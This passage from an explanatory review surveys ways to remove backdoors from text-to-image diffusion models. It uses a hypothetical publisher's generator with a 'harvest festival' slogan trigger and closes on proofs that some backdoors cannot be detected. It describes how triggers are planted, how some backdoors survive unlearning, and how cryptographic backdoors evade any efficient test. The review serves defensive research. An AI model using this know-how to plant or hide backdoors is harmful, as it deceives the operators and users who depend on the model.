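3. It makes two masks from the similarity map. The primary mask, $m_p$, covers positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold. The secondary mask, $m_s$, comes from a blurred copy of the map and catches weaker traces nearby. The software then softens the edges of both masks.

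4. It blends the triggered latent $h_p$ with the latent $h_c$ from the clean prompt:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s) + \alpha\,h_c\,m_p + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,h_c\,m_s$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

5. It blurs the result slightly to hide the joins.

Jha and colleagues intend the secondary mask to apply a gentler correction, but the printed formula discards the triggered latent almost completely wherever either mask applies. The software may therefore calculate something slightly different from the formula.

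They used the same model and the same two backdoors as in the SKD-CAG tests. The patch disappeared from all of more than 100 pictures, and the CLIP-IQA score was 0.7023, about the same as for SKD-CAG. For the black-and-white style, they claim only "partial mitigation" and give no figure. The similarity map can't single out a region when the whole picture has changed, so the correction is spread thinly across the picture. Their abstract mentions both kinds of backdoor alongside the 100 per cent removal rate, but that rate applies only to patches.

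The procedure edits the latents of one picture at a time, and Jha and colleagues mention no change to the trained weights. So despite its name, the procedure as described doesn't make the model unlearn anything. If the publisher gave its checkpoint to a partner company, the backdoor would still work, and the partner would have to run the blending software on every triggered prompt to be safe.

The blending also needs the latent from the clean prompt. An operator who has that latent could finish the clean picture and use it instead. Blending preserves the unaffected parts of the triggered picture, but there is little reason to want them if the trigger is a meaningless word.

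### Cutting out part of the network

SKD-CAG and Spatial Attention Unlearning both start from a known trigger. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) first recovers the trigger, as Elijah does, and then prunes the network by deleting parts of it. Like Elijah's designers, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues worked on models that take no prompt, and they found that the backdoors depend on a few channels (groups of weights that work together) that matter much less for ordinary pictures.

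To find those channels, Diff-Cleanse gives every channel a score:

$$I(\theta_i) = \sum_k \Big|\,\theta_{ik}\sum_{t>\mathcal{T}} \nabla_{\theta_{ik}} L_t\Big|$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the $k$-th weight in channel $i$, and $L_t$ is the training error at step $t$. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_{ik}} L_t$ measures how fast that error changes with the weight. Multiplying the weight by the gradient estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. The sum covers only the noisiest steps, after a cutoff $\mathcal{T}$.

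The software scores each channel's importance twice, once with ordinary noise and once with the recovered trigger. It deletes the 1 or 2 per cent of channels that matter most to the backdoor compared with ordinary pictures. It then fine-tunes the pruned model on pictures the model generated from ordinary noise and penalises differences from the unpruned model's noise estimates, so the standard for the repair is again the model's own clean behaviour.

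Jiang and colleagues tested detection and repair on 196 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. The models ranged from generators of tiny handwritten digits to generators of 256-by-256-pixel faces. Repair lowered the attack success rate to nearly zero, a drop of 78 to 100 percentage points depending on the attack and the type of model. It also worsened picture quality by about 3 to 4 points on FID, a measure of how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set. An older pruning method, which removes the channels that contribute least to ordinary pictures, also eliminated the backdoors, but it usually had to delete 7 to 13 per cent of the channels and worsened FID by 4 to 8 points.

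For small models, finding and deleting the channels took about a minute and fine-tuning took about 40 minutes, compared with 18 to 51 hours for the original training. The repair worked even when the recovered trigger was poor at setting off the backdoor, which is useful because an operator will rarely recover the exact trigger. When the researchers deleted scattered individual weights instead of whole channels, the backdoor often came back during fine-tuning.

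Jiang and colleagues gave the defence an advantage by using the smallest amount of pruning that eliminated each backdoor. They could check this with the attacker's real trigger, but an operator would have only the recovered one. Like Elijah, their method would not help the publisher.

### Rewriting the prompt

The publisher could instead leave the model unchanged and alter the prompts it receives. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4.1 to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the generator. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the weights, so even a customer of a closed service could do this.

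Swapping words for synonyms isn't enough, because a backdoor often responds to phrases close in meaning to its trigger. In one of PEPPER's examples, EvilEdit had tied "beautiful cat" to a picture of a zebra, and "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat) produced the zebra too. PEPPER therefore replaces words with ones that differ in meaning but describe something that looks the same. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage".

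It also lengthens the prompt with small details to reduce the trigger's share of attention. If attention were divided equally among the words, a trigger word would get a fifth of it in a five-word prompt but only a thirtieth in a thirty-word one. Chew and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and real attention is never divided so evenly.

They tested nine triggers on Stable Diffusion, using short prompts made up of "a photo of" plus the trigger and long prompts that added the trigger to captions of real photographs. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each picture showed the target. On a sample of 200 pictures, its judgements matched those of three human annotators in 98.5 per cent of cases. The table gives the attack success rate for six of the triggers, without and with PEPPER.

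| Attack | Trigger | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Armenian letter resembling "o" | 99% → 0% | 59% → 0% |
| Personalisation | beautiful car | 100% → 0% | 42% → 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | sks | 53% → 0% | 39% → 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | latte coffee | 100% → 100% | 97% → 73% |
| EvilEdit | beautiful cat | 100% → 21% | 5% → 5% |
| EvilEdit | mb pen | 100% → 0% | 1% → 1% |

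Most of the drops on short prompts are large. The low EvilEdit figures on long prompts are not evidence that PEPPER works, because that backdoor hardly ever worked on long prompts even without PEPPER. An operator whose users write detailed prompts may already have some protection against attacks of this kind.

The clear failure is the trigger "latte coffee." A wide range of related phrases can also activate VillanDiffusion's backdoor, probably including a description of a milky brown drink. The language model needed to choose a less closely related phrase, but then the picture might no longer have shown a coffee.

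Ordinary rewriting did far worse against the "mb pen" trigger. Replacing words with synonyms left the attack working every time, and asking a language model for a simple paraphrase left it working 99 per cent of the time. Polishing users' prompts, as some services already do, may therefore not be enough to disrupt a backdoor.

PEPPER's disadvantage is that it alters everyone's prompts, including harmless ones. In one case it changed a beautiful car into a "metallic chariot". In another it interpreted the meaningless trigger "sks" as the rifle of that name and produced a prompt for a workbench full of guns. The rewriting doesn't violate integrity if the operator has authorised it, but an illustrator who typed a careful description might still object to the changes. PEPPER also leaves the backdoor in the model, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge.

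### Repairing a model from one suspicious prompt

Operators usually have something less than a known trigger. A detector has flagged a prompt, and they don't know which words are responsible. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, designed a repair for this situation. (They are a different group from those behind EvilEdit and T2IShield.)

Without the trigger, the operator can't write a clean version of the prompt, so the model's own clean output is no longer available as a standard. Backdoor Sentinel uses pictures from a second generator, the reference model. This model can have a different design, and the operator doesn't need its weights or proof that it is free of backdoors. It only has to draw the flagged prompt properly, which somebody can check by looking at a few pictures. The repair then works as follows:

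1. A language model expands the flagged prompt into 100 longer ones by adding details before or after it. The original wording stays intact, so the trigger must be in there somewhere.

2. Both generators draw each prompt. This gives 100 pairs of pictures, one from the reference model and one from the backdoored model.

3. The software adds noise to the pictures and trains the backdoored model to reduce the following quantity:

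$$L = \big\|\hat{\epsilon}(x_{\text{ref},t}) - \epsilon\big\|^2 + \lambda\cos\big(\hat{\epsilon}(x_{\text{ref},t}),\,\hat{\epsilon}(x_{\text{poison},t})\big)$$

The first term is the normal training objective applied to the reference picture, with $\hat{\epsilon}$ as the model's estimate of the added noise $\epsilon$. It trains the model to generate what the reference model generated. The cosine in the second term is high when the model's noise estimates for the reference and backdoored pictures point in the same direction. Reducing the cosine breaks up the path that leads to the target. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1.

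4. Training covers only the denoising steps where the detector noticed something abnormal. For patches this was the first 20 per cent of the process, and for replaced objects the first 60 per cent.

The training takes about three minutes on one A100, a graphics card for data centres. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a lower FID means that pictures from clean prompts are closer to a clean model's:

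| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I patch, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I patch, whole sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit, dog becomes zebra | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Personalisation, dog becomes toy | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

On average, the repair cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the target from 84.9 to 1.5 per cent, which is an excellent result. Wang and colleagues summarise this as disabling 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts, but that figure includes prompts that already failed to produce the target before the repair. The average FID hardly changes, from 42.9 to 42.4, but only because a big improvement in the last row offsets a loss of quality in the other three.

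The repair also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, even though the reference model was the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success fell to zero for both patches, to 5.5 per cent for EvilEdit and to 2.5 per cent for the personalisation attack. Picture quality on clean prompts worsened a little in all four cases.

The cosine term and the restriction of training to the early denoising steps both matter. Without the cosine term, an average of 39 per cent of triggered prompts still produced the target. When the same amount of training was spread over all the steps, 30 per cent did. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues had also emphasised the early steps, by giving their attention loss more weight there, but this improved the pictures only slightly and left traces of the patch. Their result may differ because giving the early steps more weight is milder than training only on them.

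Wang and colleagues compared their repair with two methods for editing concepts, UCE and REFACT. UCE changes the cross-attention weights so that the trigger means nothing. After UCE, three of the four backdoors worked on less than 1 per cent of prompts, but removing two of those ruined ordinary pictures, raising FID above 110. REFACT, which edits the text encoder, left ordinary pictures almost unchanged but removed only the single-character trigger. The other three still worked on 37 to 82 per cent of prompts.

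EvilEdit shows why erasing a trigger can be the wrong aim. If a backdoor has tied "beautiful dog" to a zebra, making the phrase meaningless removes the zebra without restoring the dog. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of SKD-CAG and Spatial Attention Unlearning. Their own method uses reference pictures to show the model what a beautiful dog looks like. In the publisher's case, the pictures would show a harvest festival without a slogan.

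The technician should still compare the two sets of pictures before he starts training, because most alarms may be false and repairing a healthy model would reduce its quality somewhat for no benefit. The comparison would expose a slogan but could easily miss a planted bias.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What the operator needs | What it changes | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
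| Fine-tuning on clean pictures | Trigger and original pictures | Weights | Stable Diffusion 1.4; BadT2I patch and style | 97% and 81% removed |
| Concept erasure | Trigger | Weights | Same | 20% and 59% removed |
| SKD-CAG | Trigger, or part of it | Weights of the image network | Same | 100% and 93% removed |
| Spatial Attention Unlearning | Trigger | Latents of each picture | Same | 100% of patches removed; style partly, with no figure |
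| Diff-Cleanse | Weights only | Deletes 1–2% of channels, then fine-tunes | Models without prompts; BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion | Attack success near zero |
| PEPPER | A language model | Each prompt | Stable Diffusion; Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, personalisation, EvilEdit | On short prompts, attack success of 0–21% for eight triggers and 100% for one |
| Backdoor Sentinel | One flagged prompt, a reference model and the weights | Weights, at selected steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL; BadT2I patches, EvilEdit, personalisation | Attack success of 0–5.5% |

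Only the top four rows are comparable, because the same group tested those methods on the same model and backdoors. People judged the pictures in some experiments and software did in others, and some of the backdoors worked less than half the time before anyone tried to remove them. Lin and colleagues created their benchmark because the field had no comprehensive common test. None of these experiments included a hidden logo or a planted bias. The only results for repairs that change a text-to-image model's weights are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, which are both several years old.

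Backdoor Sentinel looks like the best choice for the publisher. It changes the weights, doesn't require the exact trigger and should leave the model able to draw a festival. If the trigger were an invisible character, SKD-CAG would work just as well and wouldn't need a second model.

### Why not just filter out the trigger?

A technician who knows the trigger could add a line of code that deletes it from every prompt. The model would then receive the clean prompt and draw the clean picture, which is the output that SKD-CAG trains it to imitate. The filter takes minutes to write and doesn't affect the model's ordinary pictures. If the trigger is a meaningless string and the operator controls every prompt, removing the backdoor from the model adds very little to what the filter already does.

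The best argument for removal is that models get copied. The publisher might send the checkpoint to a freelance illustrator, combine it with another model or move it to a new server, and somebody may forget the filter. A repair to the weights is copied along with the file. This matters even more to someone who shares a model publicly, since they can't make everyone who downloads it install a filter. PEPPER and Spatial Attention Unlearning lack this advantage because they don't change the weights.

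Removing the backdoor from the model also helps when the trigger consists of words that people need. Deleting "harvest festival" from the prompt gets rid of the slogan, but the illustrator gets a square with no festival in it. The technician could substitute "autumn fair", but no such swap is available for a backdoor that responds to "doctor" and "reading" anywhere in the same prompt. Repairing the model with good reference pictures can, at least in principle, keep the words and their meaning.

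A filter catches only the phrases on its list. It would have missed "pretty neko" and the prompts in which one word of a two-word trigger was enough to shift the picture towards the planted bias. Retraining may also weaken the effect of these near matches, as SKD-CAG's results with half a trigger suggest, but it may remove only the response to the phrase the operator knew. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that training image classifiers to ignore one trigger often left other triggers working, so an operator who repairs a generator should also keep the filter and the detector running.

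## Does removing the trigger make the generator trustworthy?

Suppose the technician has repaired the publisher's model, and the prompt "harvest festival" now produces an image of a festival without a slogan. The illustrators want to know whether they can rely on the generator again.

Jha and colleagues conclude that Spatial Attention Unlearning is a solid foundation for making generators more secure and reliable, "ensuring their trustworthiness for applications where the integrity of generated content is critical". Their results support the modest claim about security and reliability, but ensuring trustworthiness is a much stronger claim. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, from the same group, say only that targeted unlearning is a promising defence.

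### From removal to trust

Jha and colleagues don't spell out how a high removal rate leads to trustworthiness. An operator who wanted to make that argument would need at least six premises:

1. The operator knows the trigger.
2. The model has no other trigger.
3. The repair also works on prompts that nobody has tested.
4. The backdoor never affected prompts without the trigger.
5. The repair lasts.
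6. The attacks in the experiments resemble the attack on this model.

Even if all six premises were true, they would show only that the pictures are free of an attacker's influence. The generator could still draw pressure valves the wrong way round, for example. The conclusion also depends on all six being true, and someone who was 90 per cent sure of each, for unrelated reasons, should be only about 53 per cent sure of all six ($0.9^6$).

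### Is it the only trigger?

Both papers assume that the defender already knows the trigger and has full access to the model's weights. This is a fair way to test a repair, but it skips the hardest part of the operator's job, finding the trigger. The operator may not even have a phrase to look for, since *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trigger can be a meaning expressed in many different words.

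Finding one trigger doesn't show that there are no others. An attacker who has already altered a checkpoint can add a second backdoor with very little extra effort, and has good reason to, because a defender who finds the first may stop looking.

Finding the backdoor should make the technician more suspicious of the model, even after he removes it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 downloadable checkpoints contains a backdoor, and that 1 in 5 attackers plants a second one. The chance that the repaired model still contains a backdoor is then 20 per cent, which is 200 times the 0.1 per cent chance for a checkpoint picked at random.

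Both starting figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the repair left the second backdoor working. But the repaired model comes out worse whenever the share of attackers who plant a spare trigger is larger than the share of checkpoints that anyone has tampered with, which seems very likely.

### What a hundred test prompts can show

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested each repair on 100 random prompts containing the trigger. Their best result for the patch was 100 clean pictures. If a repair fails on a share $p$ of triggered prompts, the chance of getting 100 clean pictures in a row is $(1-p)^{100}$. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

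$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A perfect score rules out failure rates above about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A repair that fails on 1 prompt in 100 could still get a perfect score.

For the black-and-white style, the best result was 93 clean pictures. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

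With $\hat{p} = 0.93$ and $n = 100$, the 95 per cent confidence interval ($z = 1.96$) is 86 to 97 per cent. At the lower end, about one triggered prompt in seven would still produce the attacker's style.

These margins also make the methods harder to compare. SKD-CAG beat distillation without attention maps by 100 to 97 on patches and by 93 to 90 on style. If two equally good methods had three failures between them in the patch test, all three would come from the method without attention maps about one time in eight. SKD-CAG may be better, but 100 prompts are too few to establish that. The researchers also picked the best version of SKD-CAG for each backdoor after seeing the scores, which biases the best figures slightly upward.

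More testing would largely solve this problem. The technician needs about 3,000 triggered prompts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. Generating those pictures would take about six hours at 7.4 seconds each. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts and two and a half days. Checking 30,000 pictures by eye would take far longer, but software can search them for a known slogan.

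Testing more prompts won't help if they leave out the kind on which the repair fails. The calculations assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but an attacker can look for the ones that bring the backdoor back. Suppose the publisher's repair fails only when the prompt also mentions night, as 1 prompt in 100 does. A random test of 100 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of including no night scenes, and the technician would then report a perfect score. But an attacker who controlled a prompt-improvement tool could add "at night" to every festival prompt and get the slogan every time.

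The technician should therefore also try to make the repair fail, for example by varying the length of the prompts, the position of the trigger and the adapters he loads. The example prompts that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues print all begin with the trigger, but "harvest festival" could appear anywhere in a prompt.

### Damage to ordinary prompts

SKD-CAG treats the backdoored model's output on clean prompts as correct. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that this is sometimes wrong. They used the Rickrolling attack to alter the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger would turn pictures black and white. They asked the model for "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, and got a cat in colour. The backdoor had damaged the model's ability to produce the attacker's target, a black and white picture, when a user openly asked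 for it.

Chen and Zhu measured how far the backdoor had moved each prompt's encoding. Their drift score compares the encoding $f(x)$ of a prompt $x$ in the clean and backdoored models:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

The score is zero if the two encodings point in the same direction, and it rises as the angle between them grows. Chen and Zhu wrote 120 prompts related to the target by combining 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo". Another 120 prompts used the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger.

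On average, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that blurred pictures and 1.50 for one that added a dog.

A large ratio may still describe a small change, because the neutral prompts hardly moved, so the pictures are better evidence. Chen and Zhu generated a picture from each prompt with the clean model and the backdoored one, using the same starting noise, and used an unaltered copy of CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt. The score fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, for the black-and-white prompts and hardly changed for the neutral ones. The difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.001$).

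For the dog backdoor, they found no significant difference between related and unrelated prompts ($p = 0.83$). They argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still failed severely, but their figures hardly support this. The worst-affected 5 per cent of dog prompts lost at least 0.026 points, compared with at least 0.023 for the same share of unrelated prompts, and among the worst 1 per cent the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

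Earlier tests missed the damage because they averaged over all kinds of prompts, very few of which are for black-and-white pictures. A backdoored model can stay close to the original on average while failing badly at one kind of request.

Chen and Zhu explain the damage with an approximation. Let $m(x)$ be the distance and direction in which the backdoor moves the encoding of a prompt $x$. If a prompt differs by $\delta$ from the target phrase $x_0$, the difference between their movements is roughly

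$$m(x_0 + \delta) - m(x_0) \approx J\,\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the movement changes as the wording changes. The attacker's training pulls triggered prompts towards the target while trying to keep clean prompts where they were. This leaves the target phrase itself almost in place, so $m(x_0)$ is small. But the encodings around it have to make room for the triggered prompts, so $J$ can be large and phrases close to the target can move a long way. Chen and Zhu measured this sensitivity and found it consistently higher around the style prompts than around the neutral ones.

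The damage depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Chen and Zhu tested a personalisation attack that changes only the encoding of one new word, and found that clean prompts were nearly unaffected. They left testing of backdoors in the image network to future work. SKD-CAG and Spatial Attention Unlearning have been tested only on backdoors in the image network, so nobody knows whether the damage to those models was similar. The planted biases that Naseh and colleagues studied spread to clean prompts, since "professor" alone produced far more women.

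Removing the trigger will probably not repair the damage, if there is any. Chen and Zhu argue that changing the model's response to one trigger leaves in place the backdoor's changes to the encodings of all other prompts. They did not test this, but it seems especially likely for a method like SKD-CAG. If the backdoored model draws a colour picture when asked for a black-and-white photo, the student learns to do the same when the trigger is present. Picture-quality scores would not reveal the problem.

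Chen and Zhu suggest training the damaged encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. An operator who has a clean copy of the same encoder, and hasn't fine-tuned the one in use, can use the clean copy instead.

### Does the repair last?

A repair could hide the link between trigger and target without deleting it. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, NeurIPS workshop, 2025) demonstrates something close to this in generators that alter an existing picture according to a written instruction, such as repainting a photograph in the style of Van Gogh. The attacker contributes pictures to the training data, some of which contain a hidden pattern. Later the owner uses an unlearning method to make the model forget Van Gogh's style. The model appears to have forgotten it, but produces the style again when given a photograph containing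 the pattern.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL with three unlearning methods and reported a 91 per cent success rate for Van Gogh. In a larger study, *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) likewise found that some backdoors survive concept erasure and can bring back what the owner tried to remove.

In these experiments, the owner tried to remove a style or a subject without knowing that a trigger existed, and the attackers had prepared for the removal. The technician has an easier task because he knows the trigger and trains the model directly against it. The results show that a model can pass the obvious test and still contain what its owner tried to delete, but given these differences, this doesn't mean that SKD-CAG or Backdoor Sentinel would fail in the same way.

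Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, which is less convincing than their experiment. They approximate unlearning with a standard formula for deleting training examples, but they reverse its usual sign. With the usual sign, the trigger would work less well after unlearning in the cases where they predict it should work best.

Later training could also undo a repair. Diff-Cleanse reports that when scattered weights were deleted instead of whole channels, the backdoor often came back during fine-tuning. If the publisher fine-tunes its repaired model on next season's illustrations, the technician's earlier results no longer describe the model in use. He should save his triggered prompts and run them again after every change.

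### Other attacks and other models

The patch and the black-and-white style may be unusually easy to remove because the picture the user asked for is still underneath. A backdoor that turns a dog into a cat destroys part of that picture. Jha and colleagues leave other kinds of target and newer generators to future work.

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorDM, compared defences across a wider range of attacks. They planted five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that replaced a dog with a cat, and used GPT-4o to judge the pictures. They then applied T2IShield's repair, which edits the trigger so that it means nothing, and a defence that replaces words in the prompt with synonyms. The table shows attack success rates before and after each defence, calculated from the changes they report. The last column scores how accurately the model draws what clean prompts describe. Before any defence,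 this score was between 71 and 84 per cent.

| Attack | No defence | After synonyms | After T2IShield | Clean-prompt accuracy after T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0% | 0% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Personalisation, new word | 88.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Personalisation, whole model | 51.3% | – | 0% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |

Using synonyms as a defence more than halved the success of one attack but doubled the success of another. An operator who had tested this defence only on the first attack would have been badly misled about the second.

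T2IShield apparently stopped every attack, but according to the last column, the models no longer drew anything that clean prompts described. Either the repair ruined all five models or the measurement went wrong. Lin and colleagues don't comment on the zeros in that column, though they conclude that the field still needs an effective defence. A low attack success rate means little unless the model still works, because a broken generator never produces the attacker's target.

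Elijah also performed worse in the benchmark than its designers reported. For models that take no prompt and return one fixed target image, Lin and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the generated picture and the target, which a good defence should increase. Elijah raised it by 0.34 for BadDiffusion, 0.13 for VillanDiffusion and 0.04 for TrojDiff. It did not change the figure for InviBackdoor, a newer attack whose trigger is hard to see.

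Results also vary between versions of the same generator. When Lin and colleagues moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0, the success rate of BadT2I's cat-for-dog backdoor fell from 40.3 to 8.3 per cent, while that of Rickrolling's black-and-white backdoor barely changed, from 96.3 to 95.5 per cent. Attacks that respond so differently to a change of model may also respond differently to a repair. The publisher has no good reason to assume that a removal rate measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 applies to its own generator.

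### The case for removing the trigger anyway

Defenders of these methods can reply that six uncertain premises do not justify leaving a known backdoor in place. If the publisher's illustrators type "harvest festival" 500 times a year, the backdoored model produces about 500 pictures containing the slogan. If the repair fails on 3 per cent of prompts, the worst rate consistent with the patch result, about 15 of those pictures would still contain it. The training can take just a few minutes, and the pictures look about as good afterwards.

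The alternative, retraining a generator from scratch on carefully checked data, may not be feasible. Jha and colleagues call it impractical because of the cost and the size of the datasets. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about a billion parameters and learned from part of LAION-5B, which contains more than five billion captioned pictures. A publisher could download a clean copy of the base model but would lose its own fine-tuning.

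The defender may not need to know the whole trigger either. In the SKD-CAG test with half the trigger, at least 95 of 100 pictures still came out clean. Removing one backdoor may even weaken others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examined how the removal of different backdoors is related in language models, and suggests that removing several may take less work than removing each one separately. If the same is true of image generators, the 20 per cent chance of a second backdoor in the earlier example is too high for a repaired model.

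The defenders can also object that the six premises set an impossible standard. No operator can show that a generator has no backdoors, even if nobody has suspected that generator of having one. People rightly install security updates without proof that the rest of the program is free of flaws.

This is a strong reason to remove the trigger, but a weaker reason to trust the model afterwards. Most security updates fix mistakes, from which users can infer little about the rest of the program, whereas a backdoor shows that someone tampered with the file on purpose. An administrator who finds an intruder's program on a server will often rebuild the server from a clean copy, because the intruder may have left something else behind. The publisher should likewise replace the model with a clean one if it can, and repair it only if replacing it would cost too much.

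### What the evidence supports

The experiments support a narrower claim than Jha and colleagues make. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, when the defender knows the trigger and BadT2I planted the backdoor, SKD-CAG stops the patch on at least 97 per cent of triggered prompts like those in the test, and the black-and-white style on at least 86 per cent. The evidence for Spatial Attention Unlearning covers only the patch, and only pictures that the software has corrected.

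If the technician runs 3,000 varied prompts containing "harvest festival" through the publisher's own generator and none produces the slogan, he can similarly tell the illustrators that the phrase now triggers the slogan less than once in 1,000 ordinary prompts. That is a good reason to resume making illustrations, as long as somebody checks them before publication and the detector keeps running. It would not justify using the model to generate training data that nobody looks at, because a second trigger or a damaged style could go unnoticed for a long time.

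## Can a generator be proved free of backdoors?

The technician's 3,000 test prompts can put an upper bound on how often one known phrase produces the slogan, but they give no information about phrases he hasn't thought of. He would prefer a certificate that the model has no trigger. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical test could justify such a certificate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

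*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one. Write $h$ for the honest model, $\tilde{h}$ for the backdoored one, and $A$ for a test that outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. For every efficient $A$,

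$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

$n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of $n$. A test that always raises an alarm flags every model, backdoored or not, so the difference would be zero.

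Their first proof uses digital signatures, which phones also use to check that an update came from the manufacturer. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone with the public key can check a signature quickly, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

In the proof, the company runs a signature check alongside the model, treating part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the company's chosen answer replaces the model's. To find an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. Guessing is impractical, since even in a simplified version with 100 yes-or-no conditions instead of a signature, an input passes by luck about once in $10^{30}$ tries.

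Illustrators type the festival backdoor's trigger in the course of their work, so a tester who tried enough ordinary prompts would eventually see the slogan. An undetectable backdoor, by contrast, has to respond to inputs that practically never occur by chance, so the attacker must supply them, perhaps through a prompt-improvement tool. The proof therefore has little bearing on hidden advertising that ordinary users trigger themselves.

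### Testers who can see the weights

The signature proof covers testers who can only send inputs and read the outputs. It applies to any method of training a classifier or a model that outputs a number. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The argument hardly depends on what the model outputs, so it would probably also work for a hosted image generator, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not prove this.

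Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check, though without the secret key they couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor. Hiding a backdoor from this person is much harder. The 2022 proofs cover only small networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. In them, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as do several encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

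Later researchers extended the proofs to larger models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. This method is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models must contain scrambled code. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) covered already-trained image classifiers. They compared the backdoored classifier with a clean one that had a little random noise added to its weights. A tester who had the exact original file could simply compare it with the backdoored one.

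*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest result. Its backdoor lets the owner alter any input while hardly changing the model's output. The owner could, for example, make a face-recognition system match two different people. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored weights from weights without a backdoor.

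Honest models of this type contain the same weak spots, but nobody can feasibly find them. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing where one is. Whether a file has a backdoor would therefore depend on what its maker knew, and two identical files could differ in this, so inspecting the weights could not settle the question.

| Proof | What the tester sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
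| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Answers only | Any classifier, or model that outputs a number | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | All weights and training data | One hidden layer, random first weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | All weights | Networks and language models that contain scrambled code | Secure obfuscation is possible |
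| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, limits on the later layers and whole-number inputs | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard, so that nobody else can find it |

The table does not include diffusion models. Nobody appears to have proved whether a backdoor in one can be undetectable to someone who has the weights.

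### What the proofs rule out

If the assumptions hold, no efficient test can catch every backdoor in these classes of model. A certifier that approved clean models would almost always approve the undetectably backdoored ones too. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses statistics to prove a similar result, that no detector can work against all attacks without some assumption about the attacker, except where the data can take very few values.

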